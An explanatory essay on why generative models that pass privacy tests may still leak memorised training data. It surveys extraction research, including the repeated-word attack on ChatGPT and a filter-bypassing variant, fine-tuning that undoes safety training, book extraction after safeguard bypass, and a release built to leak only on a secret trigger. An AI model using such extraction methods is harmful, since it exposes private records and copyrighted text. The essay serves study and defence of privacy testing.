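# Why a generative model that passes privacy tests may still leak its training data

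## What it means for a model to memorise and leak training data

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or video after learning from many examples. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from books, web pages, computer code and other writing. Once trained, they can reproduce some passages from this material word for word. If such a passage contains somebody's address or medical history, the model can reveal it to strangers. Developers look for leaks mainly by prompting the model and checking its output. If they find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how models store text and on what they were able to try.

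### From pretraining to a finished product

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At its core is a very large set of numbers, the weights. Given a run of tokens, the computer combines them with the weights and arrives at a probability for every token that could come next. During pretraining the developer runs an enormous body of text through this calculation and adjusts the weights, little by little, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Multiplying the step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage:

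Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining raises this number for the passages in the training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model would get the best possible score by memorising which token follows every prefix in the training set. Training sets are far too big for that, so models mostly learn regularities that help with many passages at once. The privacy worry is about the passages they memorise anyway.

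To produce text, the software also needs a rule for choosing each token based on the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs can differ. Lemley and Cooper (2026) stress in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that this variation comes from the sampling rule, since the weights don't change between runs.

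Pretraining produces the base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Developers then give the model safety training, using sample answers and people's ratings of its replies, until it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Many papers call this stage alignment.

The product the public uses contains more than the model. A company usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message, and may also add filters that block certain requests or outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, point out that developers can use these parts to hold back memorised text. So a passage can be recoverable from a model but never reach users of the chatbot built on it.

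Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from captioned pictures. Most are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted pictures. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove it in steps, guided by the user's caption. There is no next token to compare, so testers measure how close a generated picture is to one in the training set. In the best-known case, which Cooper and Grimmelmann retell, researchers gave Stable Diffusion a person's name and got back a near-exact copy of a training image. A recognisable picture of a film character would not by itself count as memorisation, since it need not copy any one image.

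### Storage, output and harm

Memorisation means that a model's weights encode specific training examples, so that someone could recover them. Extraction means getting the model to output a training example, verbatim or nearly so. People often confuse the two terms. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, treats memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann use the term regurgitation when a model produces such an output without anyone trying to get it.

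Researchers usually can't locate a given sentence in a model's weights. The weights encode a memorised passage as probabilities that make the true next token far more likely than any alternative at each step. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95% of the time. Researchers therefore study memorisation through outputs. Lemley and Cooper describe a test on Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. When given a short snippet from the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, the model produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The same procedure applied to Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced only new prose in a similar style. The first result shows that the weights encode the *Harry Potter* book, but the second leaves open whether they encode parts of *Sandman Slim*.

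Harm to a person is a separate matter from memorisation and leakage. Carlini and colleagues extracted one individual's name, address, phone number and fax number from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. These details were not secret, because the person had put them online as the contact for a software project. The researchers still class GPT-2's reproduction of them as a breach of contextual integrity, the idea that information should stay within the setting for which people shared it. GPT-2 also reproduced the whole of a standard software licence, which hurt nobody. A model can also cause harm without copying a passage. One output described a real murder from 2013 and named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer, although no training document had linked the two.

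### Canaries, membership inference and the GPT-2 study

The idea of measuring leakage with planted secrets comes from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*. They called the planted text a canary: an artificial example that a developer inserts into training data in order to measure how much of it leaks. In their first experiment they added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. Given the sentence's opening and the first few digits, the model completed the number. To grade such cases they defined a score called exposure:

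exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

Here |R| is the number of canaries the researchers could have planted, and the rank is the planted canary's position when all the candidates are sorted from most to least probable under the model. A nine-digit number has a billion candidates, so a canary in first place scores about 30 and one in the middle scores 1. Memorisation peaked while the model was still improving on unseen text, so training for too long was not the cause. The researchers also used the method to recover three of ten real credit card and social security numbers from models trained on the Enron corporation's emails. Of the defences they tried, only differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can affect training, removed the problem. The test requires planting canaries before training, and Carlini and colleagues later cautioned that artificial strings may not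 behave like natural text.

Membership inference has a narrower aim, which is to determine whether a given example was in the training data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), traces the method to work from 2017. It relies on the fact that a model tends to give higher probability to text it was trained on. Raw probability is misleading, though, because any model of English gives a high probability to "Mary had a little lamb". Testers therefore compare it with the probability from a second model, or with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. The tester must already have the record, so a correct guess reveals only whether it was in the training data. That can matter a good deal if, say, all the training data came from the patients of an HIV clinic.

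The GPT-2 study, released as a preprint in December 2020 and published at a security conference in 2021, combined generation with membership inference. Many researchers then believed that large models hardly memorised at all, because they did almost as well on new text as on their training text. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, ranked them by six membership measures, and selected 1,800 to check by hand. Web searches, and a check by OpenAI against the training data, confirmed that 604 of these contained memorised training text. Many were news items, error logs and licences, but 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 held contact details, half of them for private people. One contained the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in a single training document. The team called its count an extremely loose lower bound because it had checked so few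 candidates.

### The prefix-and-suffix test

A tester who has the training data can check for memorised text directly rather than wait for it to appear. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted models with the beginnings of training passages and checked whether the models produced the original endings. They found that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training set.

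*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), best known for recovering training text from ChatGPT, gives the two definitions that later work relies on. In what follows, Gen(p) is the text that a model generates from a prompt p, and x is a training example.

- Discoverable memorisation: the training data contain p followed directly by x, and Gen(p) = x.
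- Extractable memorisation: someone without the training data can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.

The equation is the same in both. What differs is where the prompt comes from.

Take an invented record, the minutes of a tenants' meeting, about 100 tokens long. The first 50 tokens or so are the prefix:

> Minutes of the Harrow Lane Tenants' Association, 14 March. The treasurer reported that the boiler fund stood at £2,310. Under any other business, the secretary read out a letter from Mrs Ilse Tarrant of Flat 12,

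The next 50 are the suffix:

> who asked to defer her contribution until June because her treatment at the renal clinic had kept her from work since Christmas. She said the committee could reach her daughter on 0113 496 0742 in the evenings.

The tester gives the model only the prefix, has it generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding, and compares them with the suffix. If all 50 match, the model has discoverably memorised the suffix. Under this strict test, a single wrong word counts as a failure even if the clinic and phone number are correct, so some researchers also accept close matches. The passage is extractable only if an outsider who had never seen the minutes could find a prompt that makes the model produce it.

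The even split is a convention. *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge* (2023) describes a public benchmark that uses it. Carlini and colleagues also tried longer prefixes and found more memorised text. In a sample weighted towards repeated text, the six-billion-weight model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

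Greedy decoding is also a convention, and it can miss memorised text. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) instead test whether the probability that at least one of n sampled outputs matches the suffix is p or more. If a suffix has a 1% chance of appearing in any one run, greedy decoding may never produce it, but the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 runs is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The published reports on Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models used greedy decoding, so they may understate how much memorised text users could see.

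The threshold for memorisation is 50 tokens because a fluent model will match short stretches of any text by luck. If it gave each correct token a 90% chance, it would get ten in a row about a third of the time and fifty in a row about once in 200 tries. To set the threshold, Nasr and colleagues looked for overlaps in news articles written after the largest training sets were complete, found none longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe. Cooper puts 50 tokens at roughly 37 words and calls it the field's minimum.

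Shorter matches are much weaker evidence of memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on ten-token endings from Wikipedia. The model reproduced endings that were not in its training data about 24% as often as endings that were, so nearly a quarter of the apparent cases of memorisation at that length were false.

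A model can predict some 50-token passages without having memorised them. On the weighted sample, GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed about 6% of the suffixes, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that was trained on them. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Predictability would not easily explain a match on Mrs Tarrant's clinic and telephone number.

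### What a tester can see

All of these tests are behavioural, meaning they measure only a model's outputs on chosen inputs. How thorough such a test can be depends on the tester's access.

| Access | What it lets a tester do |
|---|---|
| Chat interface | Send prompts and read replies, with the system prompt and any filters in place |
| Output probabilities | Score any chosen passage, rank canaries, run membership inference |
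| Weights | Choose the decoding rule, repeat runs without limit, study or retrain the network |
| Base model | Prompt with bare text, before safety training has changed the responses |
| Training data | Use true prefixes, and check any output against its source |

Someone can have a model's weights without having its training data. GPT-2's weights were public, but "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" used only the model's probabilities and needed OpenAI to check the text it extracted against the training data.

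That last kind of access mattered more than many had assumed. The early attacks had recovered very little compared with the prefix test, either because outsiders' prompts were poor at drawing out memorised text or because nobody could recognise the text when it came out. Nasr and colleagues reran the older attack on nine open models with public training data, using five-token excerpts from Wikipedia as prompts, and automatically searched the training data for every output. From a billion generated tokens per model, they recovered between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token sequences, which showed that the older attack had been working but its users had been unable to identify the memorised text.

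## The argument that a clean test does not show a safe model

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues tried the same attack on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI did not publish that model's weights or training data. To recognise training text in the model's output, the researchers combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte corpus and searched it for the output, again counting only matches of at least 50 tokens.

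At first ChatGPT looked like the most private model in the study. It produced 50 million tokens in response to several thousand prompts, and 0.02% of them were in copied passages. The lowest rate for any other model was 0.031%. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI offered for completing text rather than for conversation, had a rate of 0.85%.

The researchers then found an unusual, repetitive request that made the chat model stop writing in its conversational style and produce text resembling web pages. Much of it was nonsense, but copied passages appeared about 150 times as often as before, which meant ChatGPT leaked more than any other model in the study. With $200 of queries they collected more than 10,000 different passages, including paragraphs from novels, complete poems and a bitcoin address. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details and found memorised ones,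 such as phone numbers and email addresses, in 16.9% of them.

The count of passages is probably far too low. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, but they had found only 70 in the corpus. The model had also produced over 93% of the passages just once, which suggests that more queries would have produced new ones. The researchers estimated the total at about a gigabyte of text, based on how a smaller open model behaved over a much longer run.

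OpenAI was by then reporting a hundred million users a week. A few other researchers had seen the same odd behaviour that summer but had not realised that the text came from the training data.

### A test with a known answer

A follow-up experiment ruled out the possibility that the chat model's rate under the usual attack was low because it had memorised less than its sibling. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that the chat model had produced and ran a prefix-and-suffix test, giving it all but the last 50 tokens of each. It supplied the missing tokens exactly in 3.5% of cases and came within about five tokens in another 4%. Given the same prefixes, the sibling completed 75% exactly, or 84% including near misses.

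This is the strongest single piece of evidence for the argument because the researchers knew the right answer beforehand. When a prefix test on a commercial model finds nothing, outsiders usually can't tell whether there was anything to find. In this experiment, the same model had already produced every passage, so each failure was a miss by the test, which missed more than nine in ten. The prefixes worked on a closely related model, so they can't be the reason. The gap most likely comes from the different training OpenAI gave the two models after pretraining.

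Nasr and colleagues give two ordinary reasons for the chat model's low score, neither of which requires it to have concealed anything on purpose. Chat software formats the user's text as one turn of a conversation and has the model start a new turn, so the user cannot simply make it continue a document. Safety training can also teach the model to decline. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to continue a memorised sentence about the BBC's staff numbers, it replied that they had not provided complete information.

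These results all concern one product from 2023. The thousand passages were the longest ones that a single attack had extracted, so the two percentages aren't estimates of how much of all the memorised text a test would find. The sibling model had also been through some safety training, and OpenAI never released the base model behind the two, so the comparison doesn't show what the chat model was like before safety training.

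### Patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

The researchers use a distinction from software security to explain what went wrong. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit is a particular attack on it. Suppose a website pastes whatever visitors type straight into its database commands. A visitor could wipe the records by typing a deletion command. The owner could stop this exploit by blocking any message that contains that command, or remove the vulnerability by rewriting the program so that it never treats a visitor's text as a command.

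The exploit against ChatGPT was the request to repeat a word, which OpenAI could stop with a filter or by training the model to refuse. The vulnerability was that the model had memorised a great deal of its training data and that users could push it out of its chatbot behaviour. Blocking one request does not fix either problem. Nasr and colleagues compare the situation to bugs that lie dormant in ordinary code, sometimes for decades, until somebody finds a way to trigger them.

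### The argument in steps

The general argument that this case supports goes as follows.

1. A model is safe with respect to a record only if nobody can recover the record from it, whether with any input they could feasibly try or after any change they could feasibly make to the model.
2. A behavioural test covers a finite number of inputs, and it covers the model only as it stands at the time.
3. Training after pretraining can change a model's outputs on the tested inputs and still leave the record recoverable.
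4. So a model that never memorised the record and a model that suppresses it on the tested inputs can get the same score.
5. So a clean score does not by itself show that a model is safe.

To suppress a record, in this sense, is only to fail to produce it on those inputs, whatever the cause.

Suppose two developers each train a model, and only the second includes the minutes of a tenants' meeting in the training data. The second model memorises them. Both developers then train their models to chat. When a tester types in the first half of the minutes, both models respond with the same question about what the user would like to do with the document. The transcripts are identical, but a better prompt might still get the second model to output a phone number from the minutes.

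The definition of safety is the step most open to dispute. A developer could reply that a product only has to withstand realistic attacks. The word "feasible" allows for that. A record that would be very expensive to extract is safe for most purposes, and Cooper treats cost as an essential part of any claim about attacks on commercial systems.

The definition covers later changes to the model because customers can make them. OpenAI has let paying customers fine-tune its ChatGPT models, which means training them further on the customers' own examples. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, the peer-reviewed successor to the 2023 study, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used two attacks that undo safety training to recover thousands of training examples from commercial models. Cooper, who worked on the 2025 study, explains that some of its experiments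 used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that ChatGPT had memorised earlier. This part of the definition matters much less if a company keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning service.

A tester can try only a finite number of prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts of 50 tokens, and how well a sample represents the rest depends on how the tester draws it.

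Only the claim about later training needs evidence, and the thousand passages provide it for one model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training hides memorised text in newer models too, though Cooper argues that the paper's main measure counts matches too short to prove memorisation.

The step from there to equal scores requires only that such a pair of models could exist. The 2026 paper *What Lies Beyond Perception* makes a similar point about abilities in general. It argues that behavioural tests can establish the minimum a model can do, but not the maximum unless the model shows its full ability when tested.

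### A strong conclusion and a weak one

People can draw a strong or a weak conclusion from this argument. The strong conclusion is that no behavioural test can distinguish a model that does not contain the record from one that contains it but suppresses it. The weak conclusion is that the tests in use do not reliably distinguish them.

A determined developer could build a model that passes a privacy test and still leaks its training data. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, constructed a release that matches a clean model on every input except one secret trigger, so any test that leaves out the trigger will miss the leak.

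For ChatGPT, the strong conclusion is false. The repetitive request was a behavioural test, since the researchers typed prompts and read what came back. The 75% result came from the same behavioural test that had failed on the chat model, but this time the testers had access to a different model. Nasr and colleagues conclude that outsiders would find it extremely difficult to audit the chat model, but that the base model "might not have been difficult to audit". OpenAI had the base model and the training data, so its staff could have run the more revealing test before release, whether or not they did.

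Even with more access, the prefix test misses some memorised text. The sibling model failed to complete a quarter of the passages exactly. Nasr and colleagues also tested the base model GPT-J, comparing the prefix test with prompts made from snippets of unrelated text. Together the two methods found roughly 5,600 memorised sequences, of which the prefix test missed 618. The researchers suspect that it missed them because of greedy decoding.

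A test of the base model can also overstate the risk. The researchers point out that any base model can produce hate speech, because it has learned from the whole internet, and that later training is meant to prevent this. A poor result for the base model therefore doesn't prove that users of the chatbot are at risk. Testing the base model was a good guide for the thousand passages only because the chat model had already produced them.

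The weak conclusion covers only particular tests at a particular time, so better tests could make it false. Later work on open models mostly supports it. *Retracing the Past* (2025) tried several attacks on safety-trained Llama models. The older attacks recovered exact 50-token passages in 0% to about 1.4% of attempts, while a new method that included fine-tuning recovered them in 2.8% to 6.0%. A developer who had run only the older attacks would have reported a much lower figure for the same weights. Even the new method failed in more than 90% of attempts, so extraction from these models remained hard for someone who knew the method.

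### "No test is ever complete"

A sceptic may object that the same argument would count against bridges and drugs that we accept as safe. Engineers open a bridge without testing every possible load, and regulators approve a drug after testing it on only a small share of the people who will take it. If incomplete testing is good enough for these, it should be good enough for chatbots.

Testing a model differs from testing a bridge because an attacker can choose the model's inputs. Drivers don't aim for a bridge's weakest joint, so a load that engineers rarely see in trials will probably be rare in service too. Someone trying to extract training data looks for prompts that make the model fail and uses each reply to adjust the next attempt, so the rarity of those prompts doesn't protect the model. Millions of people used ChatGPT every week without noticing the leak before one team found a request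 that extracted thousands of passages for $200. Once an attack like that is public, anyone can repeat it without redoing the search.

The sceptic has a better case on accidental leaks. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) separates a model's propensity to produce training text from its capability to do so. A tester measures propensity with inputs not meant to bring out memorised text, such as an empty prompt, a single common word or short sentences that do not occur in the training data, and measures capability with the actual openings of training passages. Two models can have the same low propensity but very different capabilities. A developer who wants to know whether ordinary customers will stumble on somebody's address can learn a good deal from a propensity test, provided its inputs resemble what customers type.

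The 2023 results complicate this division. Prompting a model with a true prefix is supposed to show what it can reproduce, yet doing so extracted only 3.5% of the thousand passages, though the model could demonstrably produce them all. With a chat model, a low score on a capability test may reflect only how the model has learned to answer.

Testing is still useful. If a test gets the model to output Mrs Tarrant's phone number together with the details of her treatment, the developer has found a leak and can act on it.

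### "OpenAI patched it"

Another reply is that the episode is over. Nasr and colleagues reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. They say the attack worked on no other commercial model they tried. OpenAI then began to filter out the request, so typing it in would no longer have worked.

Engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox soon found a variant that got past the filter and drew memorised text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as Breitenbach and Wood (2024) recount in *Bye Bye Bye*. The engineers reported it on 24 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed the problem and was blocking the variant by 29 January.

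*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) partly explains the drift by tracing it to an early layer of the network, which processes a long repetition as if it were the first token of a text. The paper also describes a way to trigger the same failure without repetition, so a filter that looks for repetition does not fix the flaw. It remained unclear why the failure makes the model produce training data.

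Other attacks did not rely on repetition. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word, without the researchers having to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after they bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 took far more attempts and produced only 4% before refusing to continue after the first chapter. The researchers told the companies in September, and 90 days later the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

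GPT-4.1's result suggests that safeguards can make extraction slower and less complete. This may protect users well enough in practice if a company runs the model on its own servers and responds quickly to reports. The safeguards don't help once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can leave out the filters.

The *Harry Potter* figures also don't show how likely an outsider would be to find Mrs Tarrant's phone number. Most of the book experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers mainly chose books that an earlier study had found Llama 3.1 70B to have memorised heavily, and they started each attempt with the book's opening words. An outsider looking for the Harrow Lane minutes would have neither advantage.

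## Whether safety training removes memorised text or hides it

The ChatGPT results don't show what the model was like before safety training. Meta has published both the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-3.1-405B, so researchers can compare them directly.

### One model at three stages

Liu and colleagues measured how much of several copyrighted books Llama-3.1-405B reproduced as a base model, after safety training, and after they fine-tuned the safety-trained version on novels by Haruki Murakami. Their score, book memorisation coverage, is the percentage of a book's words that appear in the model's output in matching runs of at least five words.

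The base model's coverage reached 92.0% on the book it reproduced most fully, with copied stretches of up to 2,680 words. Coverage ranged from 10.5% to 24.5% after safety training, and from 49.7% to 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami.

The fine-tuning on Murakami's novels can't have supplied the text of the other books that the model then reproduced, because his novels don't contain it. That text must have been in the weights throughout, and safety training had stopped the model from producing it. Someone who tested only the safety-trained version would therefore have concluded that the model had kept very little. Text from two French novels also appeared only after fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data was all in English.

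The best score after fine-tuning was below the base model's best, so the comparison doesn't show that all the memorised text survived. Safety training may have erased some of it, or the fine-tuned model may have needed better prompts to produce it. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

The same study included a larger experiment on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, using 81 books by 47 authors. The researchers fine-tuned each model to turn plot summaries into full prose, which is roughly what a commercial writing assistant does. They then gave it summaries, but no text, of books they had kept out of the fine-tuning data. For 30 of these books, the fine-tuning data came from the same author's other works, and for the other 51 it came only from Murakami's.

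Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.36% of the average book and never copied more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35.2% on the first group of books and 48.5% on the second, and the longest copied run passed 460 words. Fine-tuning on an unrelated author gave the higher average, probably because the second group included bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*.

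### What the coverage score counts

To calculate coverage, the researchers drew 100 outputs for each passage of a book and looked for every run of five or more words that also occurred anywhere in that book. They discarded phrases that were already in the summary. A word in the book counted as covered if any output matched it.

A five-word match can easily be a coincidence, because a phrase such as "she looked out of the" could come from thousands of novels and the models had 100 attempts per passage to produce one. The researchers estimated how much such coincidences raise the score by comparing books with outputs that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books. The average score was 11.1%, although there was no memorised text to find. GPT-4o's 7.36% and the lowest Llama score of 10.5% are below that average, so they are not evidence of memorisation.

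This check also shows that fine-tuning raises the score for reasons other than memory. The fine-tuned models' output matched the wrong book better than the original GPT-4o's output matched the right one, presumably because fine-tuning had made their prose more like a novelist's.

Cooper's complaint about short matches is justified. In the runs that used only Murakami for fine-tuning, 76.6% of the covered words lay in matches of five to nine words. Another 6.1% lay in matches of 20 to 49 words, and 5.6% in matches of 50 words or more. The field's usual minimum of 50 tokens is about 37 words, so between 5.6% and 11.7% of the covered words lay in matches long enough to count. That is roughly 3% to 6% of the average book, far below the headline figure of 48.5%.

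The average also conceals large differences between books. These are results for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on Murakami:

| Book | Coverage | Longest single match | Separate matches over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hunger Games* | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *Between the World and Me* | 53.8% | 354 words | 106 |
| *The Client* | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |

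Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me* and John Grisham's *The Client* have similar coverage, but only the Coates result is clear evidence of memorisation. GPT-4o had matched 15 consecutive words of *The Client* before any fine-tuning, so a run of 20 afterwards is weak evidence.

The same caution applies to the Llama scores, because a score of 49.7%, the lowest after fine-tuning, could come mostly from short phrases. A score near 80% is much harder to explain that way, since every score above 70% in the three-model experiment came with at least one copied run of more than 150 words.

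### Why the synthetic stories matter

Fine-tuning on Murakami simultaneously taught the models a new task, weakened their chat habits and exposed them to published fiction. The summaries were also detailed, so they might have carried some of the books' wording into the output.

To find out what was responsible, the researchers changed the fine-tuning data and kept the task the same. One version used Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the models' pretraining data. Another used 5,736 stories written by a language model, the same number of examples as in the Murakami runs. They tested both versions on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Woolf's novels recovered about as much of the book as fine-tuning on Murakami's had. The synthetic stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long copied passages.

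The models trained on synthetic stories learned the same task and received the same summaries but did not produce Atwood's sentences, so the task and the summaries were not enough to produce them. A separate check on all 81 books supports this, since the similarity between a summary and its passage had almost no correlation with the length of the copied text.

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works by reconnecting a model with material from pretraining, and that it needs text that was already in the pretraining data. The control gives weaker support to that explanation. Woolf's novels differ from the synthetic stories in literary quality as well as familiarity, so style could account for some of the gap. Fine-tuning on good novels published after pretraining would help to separate the two, and testing more than one book would make the result firmer. Neither doubt affects the conclusion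 about where the text came from, because Woolf died in 1941 and Atwood's novel appeared in 1985, so its text can't have come from Woolf's books.

### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of the first *Harry Potter* book from three of four commercial models. They avoided the problem of short matches by counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. The longest, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 9,070 words long. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue its opening.

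These results set a minimum for how much memorised text survived safety training. They can't show how much the training removed, because the companies had not published the base models for comparison.

GPT-4.1's low score of 4.0%, or about 3,200 words, is hard to interpret because it depended on when the model refused to continue. When the model would not go past the first chapter, the researchers started again at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, sometimes succeeding with an identical request. This recovered more text, although it also gave the model more of the book, and showed that some of what the model had withheld was still in its weights.

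It is less clear why scores were low in most of the other trials. The researchers usually made one run per book, and the output often drifted from the original partway through the first chapter. The models may have memorised little of the rest, or a different starting point may have brought out more. Cost limited how much the researchers could try. The *Harry Potter* run cost about $120 on Claude and $2.44 on Gemini.

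All four models date from 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's chat interface by 29 November that year. The percentages are for the versions available during the tests, so they can't be applied to the models that replaced them.

### Personal data that comes back

Novels are convenient for testing memorisation because researchers can check every word, but privacy concerns records about people. Several experiments have found that fine-tuning can make a model produce personal details it no longer gives when asked.

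An early example is *The Janus Interface* (2023), which starts from catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of models to lose access to older material as they train on new data. The paper reports that fine-tuning a model on a few real personal records, such as names paired with email addresses, helped it recover other people's details of the same kind. The attack worked through a fine-tuning service, but the attacker needed some real records to start with.

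Ordinary training can also make hidden text extractable, without an attacker. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes "assisted memorization", in which a model trains on one person's details, a test fails to extract them, and they become extractable after the model trains on other people's details. A developer could therefore run an honest test, find no leak, and later create one through routine updates.

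*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no real records. The researchers taught small open models names and email addresses from the Enron corporation's emails, then trained them further on Wikipedia text until the models gave fewer of the addresses correctly. For the attack, they had each model guess addresses and fine-tuned it on the guesses to which it gave the highest probability, without checking whether those guesses were right.

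After fine-tuning, the number of addresses GPT-2 Medium got right rose from 42 to 63 out of 100. The researchers then applied the same weight changes to a matching model that had never been trained on those addresses, and it got 13 right both before and after. The gain therefore depended on GPT-2 Medium's earlier training. If the fine-tuning had put the addresses into the weights, or improved guesses at addresses in general, the matching model would have improved too.

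The 13 correct answers show how many addresses a model could work out from the names alone. Company addresses follow patterns, and the attack relied on them, so recovery became much weaker when the researchers replaced the addresses with random strings. Mrs Tarrant's telephone number is more like a random string than a company email address. Nothing in her name predicts it, so this attack would probably do little to recover it.

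There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. The model already gave 42 of the 100 addresses before the attack, so an ordinary test would have found the problem. The attack recovered between 6 and 21 more addresses per hundred across the six models, the largest of which had only four billion weights. Further training on Wikipedia also differs from safety training. When Li and colleagues instead used an unlearning method to suppress the addresses, the attack recovered almost no additional ones, raising one model's rate from 71.0% to 71.3% and leaving another's at 32.0%.

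### Pictures that pruning only concealed

In 2024, two groups tried a more direct way to remove memorised images from the image generator Stable Diffusion, by finding and deleting the parts of the model responsible for copying particular training images. *Finding NeMo* (2024) located individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, and reported that removing them reduced memorisation "permanently" without further training. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) removed individual weights that were unusually active when the model received the captions of memorised images. After either treatment, those captions mostly stopped producing the copies.

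*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pruning had removed the memorised images from Stable Diffusion. This was partly a test of Dominik Hintersdorf's own earlier claim, as he was the first author of *Finding NeMo*. Stable Diffusion converts a caption into a set of numbers, called an embedding, which guides the removal of noise. The researchers adjusted the embedding directly, in small steps, instead of trying different captions, to see whether the pruned model could still produce the training image. They counted an image as recoverable if at least one of ten generated pictures closely matched it.

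| Images and model | Recoverable with the original caption | Recoverable with an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised images, neurons removed | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised images, weights removed | 0% | 72% |
| Images the model had not memorised | 0% | 0% |

Before pruning, the original captions recovered 98% of the memorised images. The 0% in the second row would have looked like complete success to anyone who tested only those captions. A more demanding tester could also have been misled, because the researchers found that an existing attack, designed to bring back concepts removed from an image model, failed to recover the images too.

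The adjusted embedding might have described the picture in such detail that any model could draw it. The last row of the table shows the check for this. The researchers limited the search to 50 steps, which was usually more than enough for memorised images, while forcing the model to produce an arbitrary image took over 500. The limited search could therefore recover a memorised image but could not create a copy of an arbitrary one.

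Pruning seems to have failed because the model does not store each image in one place. Very different embeddings could produce the same image, and they activated different parts of the network. The two pruning methods even selected different weights for the same image. Deleting one set of weights stopped the caption from producing the image, but other embeddings still could.

Kowalczuk and colleagues then retrained the whole model against the embeddings that brought the images back, searching for new embeddings as they went. They report that this removed the images. Their evidence is that further searches no longer found them, but a stronger search might.

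The experiment is stronger evidence about what the model stores than about what an attacker could extract. The researchers needed the model's weights and a copy of the target picture to adjust the embedding, and a stranger trying to discover somebody's photograph would not have that copy. The model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, is also old, and the researchers chose it because it was the only one with a large public list of memorised captions. Developers of newer image models have removed more repeated pictures from their training data, which reduces memorisation.

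### Famous books and private records

The best evidence about safety training comes from well-known books, which seriously limits what it can show about private records. Models memorise repeated text more readily, and a famous novel appears in pirated collections, on fan sites and in thousands of quotations, while the minutes of a tenants' meeting might appear once. Memorised text from a book may therefore survive safety training even if a single private record would not, or would never have been memorised.

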